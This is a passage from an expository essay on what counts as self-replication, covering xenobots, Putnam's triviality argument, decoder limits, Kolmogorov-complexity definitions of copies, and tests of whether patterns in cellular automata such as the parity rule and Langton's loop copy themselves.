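A dispute about what counts as a copy also followed an experiment on living cells. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, reported that small clusters of cells from frog embryos, known as xenobots, can gather loose cells into new clusters that "look and move like they do". Xenobots swim around a dish using tiny hairs, pushing loose cells into piles. The cells in a pile stick together and become another swimming cluster that can do the same.

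Pioneer Works' *These Robots Are Self-Replicating. Or Are They?* reports three generations for the basic xenobots and five for a computer-designed type that the team cut into the shape of a C, or Pac-Man. In the Wyss Institute's *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce*, a team member describes a line from the C-shaped parents to great-great-grandchildren, which is four generations of descendants, or five counting the parents.

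The offspring did not inherit the C shape. Pioneer Works describes them as "roundish clumps", and the Wyss Institute's picture shows a C-shaped parent next to a ball. Only the first generation therefore had the design that made the line last longer, and its round offspring went on to produce more round clusters.

John Timmer, science editor of *Ars Technica*, objected that the xenobots did not make true copies of themselves and so were not replicating. He thought the team had found a good way to get moving clusters of cells to organise other cells into smaller clusters. The experimenters also had to keep supplying fresh cells, but this affects how much of the work the xenobots did, not whether the new clusters resembled them.

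The C-shaped line has four steps from one generation to the next. How many of them count as reproduction depends on what the observer requires of the offspring.

| The offspring must | Steps that count | Steps that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Be a new xenobot by the team's count | 4 | None |
| Have the same general shape as its parent | 3 | The first |
| Build another xenobot | 3 | The last |
| Do both of these | 2 | The first and last |
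| Build another xenobot that meets this same requirement | 0 | All |

The last row is zero because the lineage ended. The great-great-grandchildren built nothing, so they fail the requirement. The great-grandchildren then fail because their offspring failed, and so on back to the first generation. Moore's criterion is too strict for real bacteria for a similar reason.

Every row except this last requirement gives some reproduction, so the claim that xenobots reproduced in a loose sense holds under several standards. The claim that they copied themselves is less secure, because it fails at the first step for anyone who compares shapes. Adjusting a tolerance would not settle the argument with Timmer, because he and the team compare different features. The team also has no single agreed definition of "xenobot". In *Biological Robots* (Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues), Kriegman uses the word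 to mean a reconfigurable organism, Josh Bongard defines it as a set of trajectories through "frog attractor space", and Douglas Blackiston avoids it.

Michael Levin, the lead biologist, told Pioneer Works that the team does not know whether xenobots could replicate forever, but that feeding them might give them enough energy to do so. If feeding allowed this, every step in the line would meet even the strictest requirement about building, though the first step would still fail a requirement about shape.

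## Recognising a copy in a different encoding or material

Kriegman's team and John Timmer disagreed about which visible features a xenobot's offspring had to share with its parent. Some copies share no visible features with the original. If someone types a printed program into a computer, the computer stores the inked letters as tiny regions on a disk, each magnetised one way or the other. The common ASCII code represents a capital "A" as the digits 01000001. Programmers still call the file a copy because a computer can turn the magnetised regions back into the same letters.

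To recognise a copy in a different encoding or material, an observer needs a decoder, a procedure that recovers one pattern from another in a different form. Decoders can also be useful within a single medium. With a decoder that flips every bit, an observer would recognise the self-inverting BFF programs in every generation, not just every second one. But if any decoder is allowed, an observer can find a copy of any pattern in any other.

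### A table that makes any pattern multiply

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument and replies to it. The automata have a finite list of states, a rule for which state comes next, and no input. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B.

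According to Putnam, a rock's complete physical state never repeats, because radiation from some natural clock is always reaching it. Let s₁ be the set of complete states the rock passes through in the first minute after 12:00, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. No state belongs to two of these sets. If a means "in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and b means "in s₂, s₄ or s₆", then from 12:00 to 12:07 the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the automaton's sequence ABABABA.

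The same method works for reproduction. Suppose a system passes through the states x₀, x₁, …, xₙ, no two of them the same. Choose any pattern P, and invent any history y₀, y₁, …, yₙ in which P becomes more common. Then write a look-up table D such that

D(x_t) = y_t for every t.

Each state occurs only once, so the table never needs two entries for the same state. Anyone who uses the table to interpret the system will find P multiplying. In the example below, the system is a burning candle and P is the string 0110.

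| Time | Height of candle | Reading in table 1 | Reading in table 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 20 cm | One copy of 0110 | Four copies |
| 10:00 | 18 cm | Two copies | Two copies |
| 11:00 | 16 cm | Four copies | One copy |
| 12:00 | 14 cm | Eight copies | None |

With table 1, the pattern doubles every hour. With table 2, the same candle shows it dying out.

The method fails if the run repeats. If three lamps alternate between 010 and 101, any given table produces the same reading at ticks 0, 2 and 4, so an observer can find at most two different numbers of copies. More generally, a deterministic system that returns to an earlier state repeats the same cycle for ever. If every reading contains finitely many copies, the number of copies then has an upper limit, and no table will satisfy Moore's criterion. But if a run continues for ever without repeating, some table will satisfy the criterion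 for any pattern.

Almost every changing system has some decoder under which P multiplies, so we learn nothing about the candle by finding one for it. A useful claim about reproduction has to restrict the decoder, the system, or both.

### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers's objection to Putnam is that an automaton's rule covers more than one run. The rule implies that whenever the machine is in state A, however it got there, it will go to state B. Chalmers does not object that Putnam's sets of states are unnatural, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would settle the matter. Goodman's doubts about similarity are closely related.

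The rock does not meet this requirement. If conditions around it had been slightly different at 12:03, it might have entered a state that belongs to neither a nor b. The automaton may also have states C and D that it did not enter during those seven minutes, and Putnam's construction assigns no states of the rock to them. Chalmers concludes that Putnam has matched the rock only to a trace of the automaton, the sequence of states from a single run.

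Claims about reproduction also imply what would have happened in other circumstances. If a bacterium had carried a certain mutation, its daughters would probably have carried it too. If the bacterium had not been there, neither would its daughters. The candle's table has no entry for a parent with the mutated string 0111, so it doesn't specify what that parent's offspring would have been.

However, Chalmers shows that a slightly more complicated system can meet these requirements. It needs a clock, which goes reliably through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Marks on a rock can serve as a dial. Let [i, j] be the state in which the clock is at i and the dial is at j.

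1. With the dial at 1, match [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on to the states that the automaton goes through on its actual run.
2. Pick a state of the automaton that has not come up. Match it to [1, 2], and match its successors to [2, 2], [3, 2] and so on.
3. Repeat with new dial settings until every state of the automaton has a match.

Every transition in the automaton's rule now holds, including those that never occur on the actual run.

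This result applies to reproduction because a cellular automaton on a finite grid is a finite automaton without input. A ring of nine cells, each 0 or 1, has 2⁹ = 512 states. So a steadily burning candle with a dial of 512 settings implements spreading activation on the ring for as long as it burns, whatever 0s and 1s the ring starts with. The same construction works for a finite grid containing a Langton loop, though the dial would need vastly more settings.

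The candle still lacks separate places for the copies. If a grid holds two loops, someone can destroy one by changing its cells, and the other will carry on. No part of the candle belongs to only one copy, so the only way to remove a copy is to turn the dial, which changes the reading of the whole system. Chalmers moves on to automata whose states consist of several parts, because implementing one of these constrains a physical system much more. Similarly, for reproduction, each copy should have its own region, and the same decoder should read all of them.

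Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, disputes the relevance of the requirement about other possible runs. The paper defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a given program on a given input. This would be enough for the triviality argument if "the pattern reproduced" describes only what happened on one occasion. Chalmers's reply would then not help, and only restricting the decoder would avoid the argument.

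### Limits on the decoder

Cotler and colleagues introduce a restriction of this kind for computation. Let T be one step of a computer, F one step of a cellular automaton, E an encoder that writes the computer's starting tape c into the automaton, and D a decoder that reads a tape back out. Apart from adjustments for delays and shifts, the automaton simulates the computer if

D(Fⁿ(E(c))) = Tⁿ(c) for every c and every n.

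They require the encoder and decoder to be computationally simpler than the computation credited to the automaton, and give two examples of what could happen without this requirement.

In one example, the automaton only adds a 1 to a row of 1s at every step. The decoder counts the 1s, then runs a universal computer on the original tape for that many steps. The equation holds even though the automaton only counts steps. In the other example, the automaton shifts everything one cell to the left. The encoder works out the entire computation in advance and writes the results in a line, so each shift brings the next result to the place where the decoder reads.

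The formal definition excludes both. The encoder may write freely only in a finite region and must fill the rest of the grid with a background made from a few repeating patterns, so it cannot write out an endless future. The decoder must finish within a time limit that depends on the size of the tape it is recovering. Some programs loop for ever on a short tape, so the row of 1s eventually becomes too long for the decoder to count in time.

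These limits still allow complicated codes. Rule 110, a one-dimensional automaton with two states per cell, can simulate any Turing machine by way of two other kinds of machine. Cotler and colleagues show that the combined encoding and decoding takes polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the tape's length.

A time limit of this form would not exclude the candle. A decoder could measure the candle, work out that it has been burning for t hours, and write 2^t copies of 0110. This takes little longer than writing the answer, and the decoder's program is short. But this decoder breaks the general principle, because it does the multiplying that the observer attributes to the candle. Requiring the decoder to read each region separately would exclude the candle more directly. The description of the Game of Life in 0E0P metacells meets this requirement, because the same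 procedure reads every metacell as a single larger cell.

### A definition with almost no decoding

For self-replication, Cotler and colleagues compare cells directly and allow only a few transformations. Their "local pattern" is a sequence of different arrangements, P = (P₀, P₁, …, P_{T−1}), that a finite region goes through in T successive steps. Another region contains a copy if it goes through an equivalent sequence P′. The copy may be in a different place, rotated or reflected, and it may start at a different stage. In symbols, there must be a map φ of the grid that preserves distances, and a stage σ, such that

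P_i = P′_{(σ + i) mod T} ∘ φ for every i.

The pattern self-replicates if there are times n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < … and numbers k₁ < k₂ < k₃ < … such that exactly k_i copies exist at time n_i. Requiring an exact number excludes patterns that already occur infinitely often in a repeating background. T must be at least 2, so a pattern that never changes does not qualify. An inverted copy, with 0s and 1s swapped, does not count.

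Cotler and colleagues present this as a minimal condition for non-trivial self-replication, but some doubtful cases also meet it. In the Game of Life, a pattern called a glider gun sends out a new glider every 30 steps. These gliders meet the condition, although no glider makes another.

Taken literally, the condition even admits spreading activation in two dimensions, which it was meant to exclude. Let the pattern be a single cell that changes from 0 to 1 in one step. If every cell has eight neighbours and the run starts with a single 1, there are 8 such cells at step 0, 16 at step 1 and 24 at step 2. The informal version of the definition includes a repeating period, and requiring the sequence to repeat would exclude this case.

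Cotler and colleagues use the condition to show that universal computation can be possible in a system where self-replication is not, even though von Neumann built his self-reproducing machine around universal computation. Their example is a one-dimensional automaton. Each cell holds a symbol and an arrow, and may also hold a head, the part of a Turing machine that moves along the tape, reading and writing. When a head leaves a cell, it marks the cell with an arrow showing which way it went. Heads stop permanently if they become neighbours, and a head also stops if it is about to enter a cell that another head has marked. As a result, no head can reach the starting position of the next head on either side.

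A single head on an unmarked tape can run any program, so the automaton is Turing-universal. But only heads cause changes, the rule never creates new heads, and existing heads cannot pass one another's starting positions. A finite figure therefore cannot set off activity in an ever-growing number of places, which an increasing number of changing copies would require. The automaton therefore has no self-replicating local pattern.

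The theorem depends on how the observer recognises copies. A head can write 0110 repeatedly along its tape, and an observer who compares only symbols will find more and more copies. The head can also simulate, step by step, a grid on which Langton's loops multiply, and a fast decoder can turn the tape into pictures of that grid. Cotler and colleagues would not count these copies, because they distinguish copying a description from copying the mechanism. Their example is a quine, a program that prints its own text but does not make another machine to run it.

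A stricter kind of simulation, in which the same local code translates every block of cells, preserves self-replication. An automaton that can simulate all others of the same dimension in this way also supports self-replicators that can carry out any computation.

### Copies as shared information

*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026, preprint) takes nearly the opposite approach. It allows a copy to be in any computable code, but penalises the code by the length of its description. The penalty is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(v | x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs v when given x on one fixed universal computer, called the reference machine.

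Suppose x is a string of 1,000 random bits. Its bitwise inverse differs from x in every position, but a very short program ("flip every bit") turns either string into the other. A string that differs from x in only ten random positions looks much more like x, but a program that produces it from x must include those positions. There are about 2⁷⁸ ways to choose ten positions out of 1,000, so this usually takes about 78 bits. The table omits the small fixed part of each program's length.

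| String | Digits that differ from x | Bits needed to produce it from x | Copy if 10 digits may differ | Copy if 50 bits are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Bitwise inverse | 1,000 | 0 | No | Yes |
| x with ten random errors | 10 | About 78 | Yes | No |
| Unrelated random string | About 500 | About 1,000 | No | No |

In the definition for cellular automata, the parent occupies a box A at the start, and x is its contents. A candidate offspring occupies a box B at time t, and v is its contents. Let y be the contents of all the other starting cells that could have affected B by then. Let θ stand for the automaton's rule, the time t and the positions of the boxes. For a chosen number of bits k, the candidate is a descendant if it meets three conditions:

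1. K(v | θ, x) ≤ k. Given the parent, producing the offspring takes at most k further bits.
2. K(v | θ, y) ≥ K(v | θ) − k. Knowing the surroundings shortens the description of the offspring by at most k bits.
3. K(x | θ, v) ≤ k. Given the offspring, recovering the parent takes at most k further bits.

If the parent starts in empty space, the first two conditions hold for any k above a small constant, because the surroundings contain no information and anyone who knows the rule and the parent can calculate everything that follows. Only the third condition then decides what counts as a copy. A scrambled but complete record of the parent passes it, while debris from which nobody could reconstruct the parent fails. K measures the length of the decoding program, not how long it takes to run, so a record that took a billion years to unscramble would still pass. The limits Cotler and colleagues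 place on decoders mainly concern time, so the two approaches could disagree about such a record.

A parent proliferates if, for every N, there is a time at which N separate descendants exist. The copies then share much of their information. If the parent contains 1,000 bits of information and k is 50, describing eight descendants together takes at least 7 × 1,000 − 8 × 100 = 6,200 fewer bits than describing them one by one, apart from smaller logarithmic terms. An automaton that copies every figure also meets this criterion, so Doubrovinski adds interventions to test whether the parent contributed to the copying.

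### Why Kolmogorov complexity

Doubrovinski also gives a theorem to justify using K. Suppose someone proposes another notion of "x determines y up to k bits", and it meets three requirements:

- Effectivity: a computer can list all the true statements of this form.
- Counting: for each x and k, there are at most 2^(k+a) such strings y, where a is a constant.
- Re-encoding: if a program g turns x into y, then x determines y up to the number of bits needed to describe g, plus a constant.

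Let K_D(y | x) be the smallest k for which x determines y in the proposed sense. Then

K(y | x) ≤ K_D(y | x) + 2 log₂(K_D(y | x) + 2) + c,

where c is a constant, and a similar inequality holds with K and K_D exchanged. The two measures therefore agree up to logarithmic terms. When the complexity is 1,000 bits, the logarithmic term is about 20.

By effectivity, a program can list the strings that x determines up to k bits. By counting, a (k + a)-bit number is enough to give y's place in this list. That number and k together form a description of y given x, which proves the inequality above. In the other direction, the shortest program that turns x into y is a re-encoding, so the third requirement applies to it.

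The counting requirement excludes look-up tables that add no bits to the measure, since x would otherwise determine every string with zero additional bits. The re-encoding requirement is more open to dispute. Suppose an observer compares strings digit by digit and counts the bits needed to specify the position of every difference. This measure meets the first two requirements but not the third, because it assigns about 10,000 bits to the inverse of a 1,000-bit string. Someone who denies that an inverted pattern is a copy therefore has no reason to accept the third requirement. Doubrovinski acknowledges that the theorem does not derive K "from nothing", because this requirement already measures transformations by the length of their descriptions.

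According to the preprint's declaration, the AI system Claude formulated and proved this theorem and wrote the definitions and proofs for cellular automata.

### What the observer still has to choose

Changing the reference machine alters K by at most a constant, roughly the length of an interpreter that translates programs for one machine into programs for the other. The constant is the same for all strings, so it hardly matters for a pattern with a million bits of information, but it can matter for Langton's loop. Listing the states of the loop's 86 cells takes 258 bits, at three bits per cell, so an interpreter of 300 bits would be longer than the list.

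The slack k acts as a tolerance, so raising it from 50 to 100 changes the verdict on the string with ten errors. It also sets a lower limit on how complex a pattern must be for the definition to assess it usefully. If a program of at most k bits can output the parent from the rule alone, the third condition holds for every candidate, because the program can ignore the candidate. Nine bits are enough to list the cells in a glider's 3 × 3 frame. With k at 50, and assuming the fixed costs are small, any debris from a glider in empty space would therefore pass as its descendant if it sat in a separate box of the right size.

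Larger patterns may have short descriptions too. Doubrovinski points out that if a computer could find a replicator by searching through all patterns, the search program would be a short description of it. The definition therefore does not require the parent to contain much information, but the third condition is then no real test of a parent that contains little.

The observer also needs a rule for separating regions. Doubrovinski requires each box to contain at least one non-quiescent cell and to have a border of quiescent cells on all sides. This rule, not the information measure, excludes spreading activation, because a single block of 1s stays in one piece and never provides a second box. It also excludes copies that touch each other.

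Finally, B must be a shifted version of A, though Doubrovinski notes that the definition could admit rotated and reflected copies in the same way. A shifted box is the same size as the original, so a copy that writes every digit twice, turning 0110 into 00111100, is too long to fit, even though it is easy to decode. By the same standard, a program on disk would be a copy of the printed one only if it took up the same amount of space.

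Even after making all these choices, an observer cannot calculate K in general, because no program computes it for every string. The observer can confirm the first and third conditions by finding a short enough program, but failing to find one does not show that none exists. The second condition is harder, because it requires showing that the surroundings do not provide a much shorter description of the offspring. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that a consistent formal theory cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above a certain limit, which depends on the theory. The second condition holds automatically in empty space, but there may be no way to confirm it when the surroundings are complicated.

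In practice, people can estimate how much information two patterns share by measuring how much space a file compressor saves when it compresses them together instead of separately. Ordinary compressors look for repeated sequences. If the input is 1,000 random bytes followed by their bitwise inverse, the compressor will find almost no repetition, and the two halves will look unrelated. If the observer first inverts every bit of the second half, the compressor will save nearly half the space. A large saving is therefore good evidence that two patterns share information, but the lack of one may only mean that the compressor cannot detect how one pattern encodes the other.

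## Whether the pattern or its surroundings did the copying

Two long patterns that share nearly all their information are unlikely to match by chance, but one may not have made the other. Two photocopies of a page, for example, match because the machine copied both from the same original. To judge whether a pattern reproduced itself, an observer has to separate the pattern's contribution from that of its surroundings, which in a cellular automaton include the rule that updates the cells.

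### Two rules that copy too easily

Under the infection rule, also called spreading activation, a live cell switches on its neighbours. The cell only has to be present, since it has no parts that could direct anything. Cotler and colleagues compare such cases to red dye spreading through water, which nobody would call a self-replicating organism. Requiring copies to be separate is enough to exclude the infection rule.

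This requirement does not exclude the parity rule. On a line of cells, the parity rule makes a cell 1 at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1 now, and 0 otherwise. The table shows what happens to 1101.

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 000011010000 |
| 1 | 000111001000 |
| 2 | 001101110100 |
| 3 | 011101010010 |
| 4 | 110100001101 |

At step 2 there are two copies side by side, and at step 4 there are four empty cells between them.

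A little algebra explains why. Write a pattern as a polynomial, with a term xⁱ for each 1 at position i, so that 1101 becomes 1 + x + x³. Each 1 contributes to the cell on either side of it, so one step multiplies the polynomial by x + x⁻¹. Two contributions to the same cell cancel, which means that we can drop any term with an even coefficient (arithmetic modulo 2). Two steps therefore multiply the polynomial by

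(x + x⁻¹)² = x² + 2 + x⁻² = x² + x⁻².

Squaring again gives x⁴ + x⁻⁴, and in general 2^k steps multiply the polynomial by x^(2^k) + x^(−2^k). Multiplying by a power of x only shifts a pattern along the line. After four steps, 1101 has become

(1 + x + x³)(x⁴ + x⁻⁴) = (x⁴ + x⁵ + x⁷) + (x⁻⁴ + x⁻³ + x⁻¹),

which is one copy four cells to the right of the original position and another four cells to the left.

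There are four copies after 12 steps and eight after 28. The number falls back to two at steps 16 and 32, much as it does for the HighLife replicator, but it has no upper limit. The same calculation works for any finite pattern once 2^k is large enough to separate the copies, so every finite pattern passes Moore's test. Doubrovinski proves this for a two-dimensional version usually attributed to Edward Fredkin. The parent can be as complicated as the observer likes, so requiring a complicated parent does not exclude the parity rule either.

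### What Burks, Langton and von Neumann required

Burks ruled out trivial cases of self-reproduction by requiring universal computation. Langton objected that this "eliminates all naturally occurring self-reproducing systems as well", because nobody had shown that any of them was equivalent to a Turing machine. Adams and Lipson quote this objection in *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* and mention that some people have since claimed otherwise. Cotler and colleagues' automaton supports universal computation but not self-replication, which is another reason to doubt the test.

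Langton proposed a weaker criterion. The parent must actively direct the copying, and must both carry out and copy its stored information, as von Neumann's machine does. In Langton's loop, a train of signals circulates inside a sheath. Where an arm leaves the loop, each signal splits into two copies. One stays in the loop, and the other travels down the arm and makes it extend or turn. According to Byl's *Self-reproduction in small cellular automata*, Langton also required the process to end with two copies that match the original in structure and behaviour. Byl's 20-cell figure produces an exact copy of itself after 46 steps, and by step 50 has returned to its initial arrangement, rotated by 90 degrees.

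Langton's criterion excludes the infection and parity rules, because nothing in a lone 1 or in 1101 serves as an instruction. But it is hard to say how much of the copying a parent must direct. Langton's loop also depends at every step on a rule that determines what each cell does next. Adams and Lipson point out that every self-replicating pattern in a cellular automaton relies on the rules, just as cells and viruses rely on physics.

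A pattern can also contain part of von Neumann's design and leave the rest to its surroundings. Taylor's *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* examines Tierra, a system in which short programs copy themselves in a computer's memory. Von Neumann's machine contains a constructor, a copier and a controller that operates them in turn, and its tape describes all three. A Tierra program contains only the copier. The operating system, which the program cannot change, supplies most of the constructor and controller.

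Von Neumann had a different test for trivial cases. He observed that growing crystals reproduce by any naive definition, and suggested requiring that a self-reproducing system also be able to undergo inheritable mutations. Taylor thinks that later researchers lost sight of this requirement when they concentrated on how much of the copying the rule does. The infection rule fails von Neumann's test because it has only one kind of live cell, so there is nothing to inherit. The parity rule passes easily, because if 1101 is changed to 1001, all the copies will be copies of 1001. But Taylor notes that if the surroundings copy every configuration equally well, there is no basis for natural selection to favour one over another. Heredity alone therefore doesn't show that the parent contributed anything beyond its own shape.

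### Measuring the difference a pattern makes

Adams and Lipson stop trying to separate trivial from non-trivial cases. They ask how much more of a pattern there will be later if it is present now, and they deliberately ignore what controls the copying. Their measure has four ingredients:

1. A dissimilarity measure gives the difference between any two parts of the world.
2. A tolerance, ε, sets how different a part may be and still count as an instance of the pattern S.
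3. The presence of S in a state E, written P(E, S), is the probability that a randomly chosen part of E is within ε of S. On a finite grid, this means counting the matches and dividing by the number of parts.
4. The baseline, B, is a state as similar as possible to E but without S.

Let Eᵢ and Bᵢ be the states that E and B lead to after i steps. The self-replicability of S is

R = lim(t→∞) ln [ΣP(Eᵢ, S) / ΣP(Bᵢ, S)],

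where both sums run from i = 0 to t. It is zero if putting S into the world makes no difference to how much of S there is over time, positive if there is more, and negative if there is less.

For a crystal that grows exponentially from a seed, the score depends on how likely a seed is to form by itself. At a chance of 0.1 per unit of time, adding a seed gives a score of 2.35. At 0.999, the score is only 0.13, because a crystal would almost certainly have started growing anyway.

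If S can never arise unless someone puts it there, the bottom sum is zero. The formal definition leaves this case undefined, but Adams and Lipson treat the score as infinite in their discussion. Their example is mechanical units, designed by L. S. Penrose, that link into pairs only if a linked pair is already present. When Adams and Lipson altered the model so that pairs could occasionally form by accident, the score fell to between 0 and 0.69, depending on where in the row the first pair stood.

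By this reasoning, a live cell under the infection rule also scores infinity against an empty grid, and so does every pattern under the parity rule. A factory that copies anything put into it raises the same problem. Adams and Lipson acknowledge this and hope that trivial cases will tend to have low scores, as some patterns of light in a ring of optical fibre do. The score measures how much later copies depend on the pattern's presence, and they can depend on it entirely even when its surroundings do almost all the copying.

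### One ring and several baselines

Adams and Lipson's simplest example is a ring of seven cells. A cell is filled at the next step if zero or two of the three cells made up of itself and its two neighbours are filled now. S is three filled cells in a row, and the starting state has four in a row, 1111000. The ring returns to this state after 14 steps, during which S occurs 13 times, counting overlapping occurrences separately.

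For the baseline, they empty one of the two middle cells. S then occurs 7 times in 14 steps, so the score is ln(13/7), or about 0.62. They add that the score is zero if the observer instead empties a cell at the end of the row. Their counts also allow a comparison with an empty ring, which alternates between completely empty and completely full.

| Baseline | Occurrences of S in 14 steps | Score |
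|---|---|---|
| 1011000 (a middle cell emptied) | 7 | ln(13/7) ≈ 0.62 |
| 1110000 (an end cell emptied) | 13 | ln(13/13) = 0 |
| 0000000 (all cells emptied) | 49 | ln(13/49) ≈ −1.33 |

The result is zero because emptying an end cell leaves three filled cells in a row, so the baseline still contains S. The baseline is also, apart from a rotation, a state that the original ring reaches after seven steps, so the two runs go through the same cycle. Adams and Lipson's definition does not permit this baseline.

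The problem remains under this definition. Suppose the ring starts with exactly three filled cells, 1110000. Emptying the middle one gives 1010000, and emptying an end one gives 1100000 or 0110000. None of these contains S, so all are permissible baselines one cell away from the start. But they all lie on the same 14-step cycle as the starting state, and the score is zero each time. Three filled cells in a row therefore score 0.62 or 0 depending on whether a fourth filled cell was beside them.

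In a finite deterministic world every run eventually enters a cycle, so a sum over all time compares two cycles and discards the information about where each run started. A sum over a few steps would keep that information, but the observer would have to choose how many. Removing S from the ring also changes something else, such as the number of filled cells or the gaps between them. To credit S with the difference, an observer needs a reason to think that these other changes don't matter, and the measure does not provide one. Adams and Lipson conclude that replicability is a property of a pattern and its context together. They found that no pattern had a positive score on a ring of five cells.

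### Deleting one cell at a time

Yin (2026), in *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram*, tests patterns by damaging them. The study covers all 262,144 two-state rules on a square grid in which a cell's next state depends only on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are live. The Game of Life, HighLife and an eight-neighbour parity rule all belong to this set. There are three tiers of detection:

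1. The program runs a rule for 256 steps from random starting grids and looks for a connected figure that becomes more numerous, counting rotated and reflected copies.
2. It repeats the search over 512 steps.
3. It puts one of the multiplying figures alone on an empty grid, checks that it still multiplies, and then runs it again with a single cell deleted. The rule passes if at least half of ten such deletions prevent replication.

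| Tier | Rules tested | Rules that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proliferation | 262,144 | 20,152 (7.69%) |
| 2. Longer run | 1,000 of those that passed tier 1 | 978 (97.8%) |
| 3. Single-cell deletion | The 978 that passed tier 2 | 203 (20.8%) |

Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate that 1.56% of the rules, or about 4,100, support what Yin calls causal self-replication.

The first tier is easy to pass. One of its indicators is that the same figure of two or more cells appears at least three times across all the snapshots of a run. Read literally, this would include a single figure that sat still for three snapshots, much like the pebble that satisfies Misra's definition. Figures can also become common by forming out of random debris, without one producing another.

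The third tier excludes such cases but also some good candidates. Of the 775 rules that did not pass it, 571 had figures that multiplied when alone but still did so after most deletions. Another 119 had figures that multiplied only from random grids, and Yin could not test the remaining 85. Yin accepts that the 571 may be a class of robust self-replicators. A bacterium would also fail this kind of test, because it can lose one protein molecule and still divide, and so would a BFF program in which most of the bytes never run. Counting the robust figures would raise the estimate from 1.56% to about 6%.

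It is also unclear when a deletion has prevented replication. If we delete the last cell of 1101 and run the parity rule, there are two copies of 1100 at step 4. An observer looking for 1101 would say that the deletion prevented replication, so 1101 passes the test perfectly. But one looking for copies of the damaged pattern would say that the deletion made no difference, so 1101 fails completely.

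Yin plots how often rules pass the first tier against two properties. One is λ, the proportion of entries in the rule's table that produce a live cell, and the other is F, which measures how readily the rule disturbs an empty background. Replicating rules cluster where λ is between about 0.15 and 0.25 and F is between about 0.2 and 0.3. This region appears under three ways of calculating F, but its peak moves from 0.225 to 0.275 to 0.375.

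The rates vary much more with the search procedure. Among the 1,024 rules in which a cell has only four neighbours, 33.2% passed the first tier when Yin ran four starting grids at each density for 512 steps. With one grid and 256 steps, 4.79% passed.

Yin also re-ran a sample of the eight-neighbour rules for 512 steps. At the census's usual settings, 99.9% of the rules that had originally passed did so again, but so did 66% of those that had originally failed. A stricter threshold reduced the 66% to 40%. Yin calls these false positives, which assumes that the shorter run gave the right answer. The result also makes the second tier less convincing, because that tier used the same 512 steps and many of the rejected rules would probably have passed it too. In all 12 combinations of settings, the original passes still passed clearly more often than the original failures, so the map's general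 shape is more reliable than the percentages.

### Which changes the offspring inherit

Deleting a cell shows whether it affects the copying. Doubrovinski's definition of self-reproduction also depends on whether the change reappears in the offspring. The definition starts from von Neumann's scheme, in which a machine builds its offspring from a description on a tape. If the description is altered, the offspring's tape carries the alteration. A damaged parent machine either produces no offspring or builds a sound one from the undamaged description. Biologists similarly distinguish heritable changes in an animal's germ line from injuries to its body, which its young don't inherit.

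To test a region of the parent, the observer replaces its contents with each possible arrangement of states and looks at the place where the offspring should be. The region is heritable if, for at least half of the replacements, the offspring reveals what the replacement was, to within k bits. It is somatic if, for at least half of them, the offspring carries at most k bits of information about the replacement. A parent reproduces itself if the observer can divide it into a code and a machine such that:

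1. The parent proliferates, in the sense of leaving any number of separate descendants that share its information.
2. The code is heritable and the machine is somatic.
3. Given the rule and the code, describing the machine takes at most c further bits.
4. If the observer blanks out the machine, the code alone does not proliferate.

The infection rule fails the first condition, and the parity rule fails the fourth. If an observer calls the first half of 1101 the code and the second half the machine, then blanks out the machine, the remaining 1100 still becomes two copies of itself after four steps, so the supposed machine contributed nothing to the copying. Doubrovinski proves that the same happens for any finite pattern, however the observer divides it, provided that k is above a small constant.

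The definition also distinguishes von Neumann's machine from its parts. The constructor alone can build another constructor but does not copy the description, so its offspring cannot reproduce. The copier alone can copy a tape but not itself.

However, the preprint does not prove that any pattern meets all four conditions. It only conjectures that von Neumann's machine does. Proving this would require specifying a complete version of the machine, then showing that successive generations never collide. A simulation could not show that because it covers only finitely many generations.

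Some familiar reproducers may fail this definition. Any change to a Langton loop destroys its ability to reproduce, so its signals are not heritable in this sense. A bacterium's DNA has a similar problem under the same test. Most replacements of an entire genome would be random sequences, and a bacterium with a random genome would die without dividing. Treating only a dispensable stretch of DNA as the code would not help, because the rest of the cell could not be worked out from it. The test would work much better if it changed one letter at a time, since bacteria survive and pass on many such mutations. As it stands, the definition seems open to Langton's objection to Burks.

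### Two rules with the same history

Doubrovinski also proves that observation without intervention is not always enough. In a simple model, every object consists of a tape and a machine, and has two offspring. Both offspring always receive a copy of the tape. One rule builds each offspring's machine from the first two digits of the tape, while another copies the parent's machine.

| Parent's tape and machine | Offspring if the rule builds the machine | Offspring if the rule copies the machine |
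|---|---|---|
| 0110 and 01 | 0110 and 01 | 0110 and 01 |
| 0110 and 11 | 0110 and 01 | 0110 and 11 |

Starting from the parent in the first row, both rules produce the same family tree in every generation. Any criterion that uses only the family tree, including any measure of shared information, must therefore give the same result for both rules. Yet the tape determines the new machine under one rule and plays no part under the other. Changing the parent's machine to 11 reveals this difference in a single generation.

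The result applies to a criterion that uses only the record of one undisturbed run. An observer who knows the rule can work out the second row without intervening. In a real population, accidental changes can serve the same purpose as an experimenter's intervention. If a machine happens to change from 01 to 11, its offspring will show which rule is operating.

A second result is that a pattern can look specially suited to reproduction when the rule already contains the structure it needs. Suppose a rule produces offspring only when the machine matches a key of 20 binary digits, and then writes the same key into each offspring. Only about one machine in a million works, so an observer who counted working machines would credit the parent with 20 bits of specialised structure, even though the key is already in the rule. The parent would also do very well in a deletion test like Yin's, because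 changing any digit of the key stops reproduction. Doubrovinski concludes that we must measure the parent's information relative to the rule.

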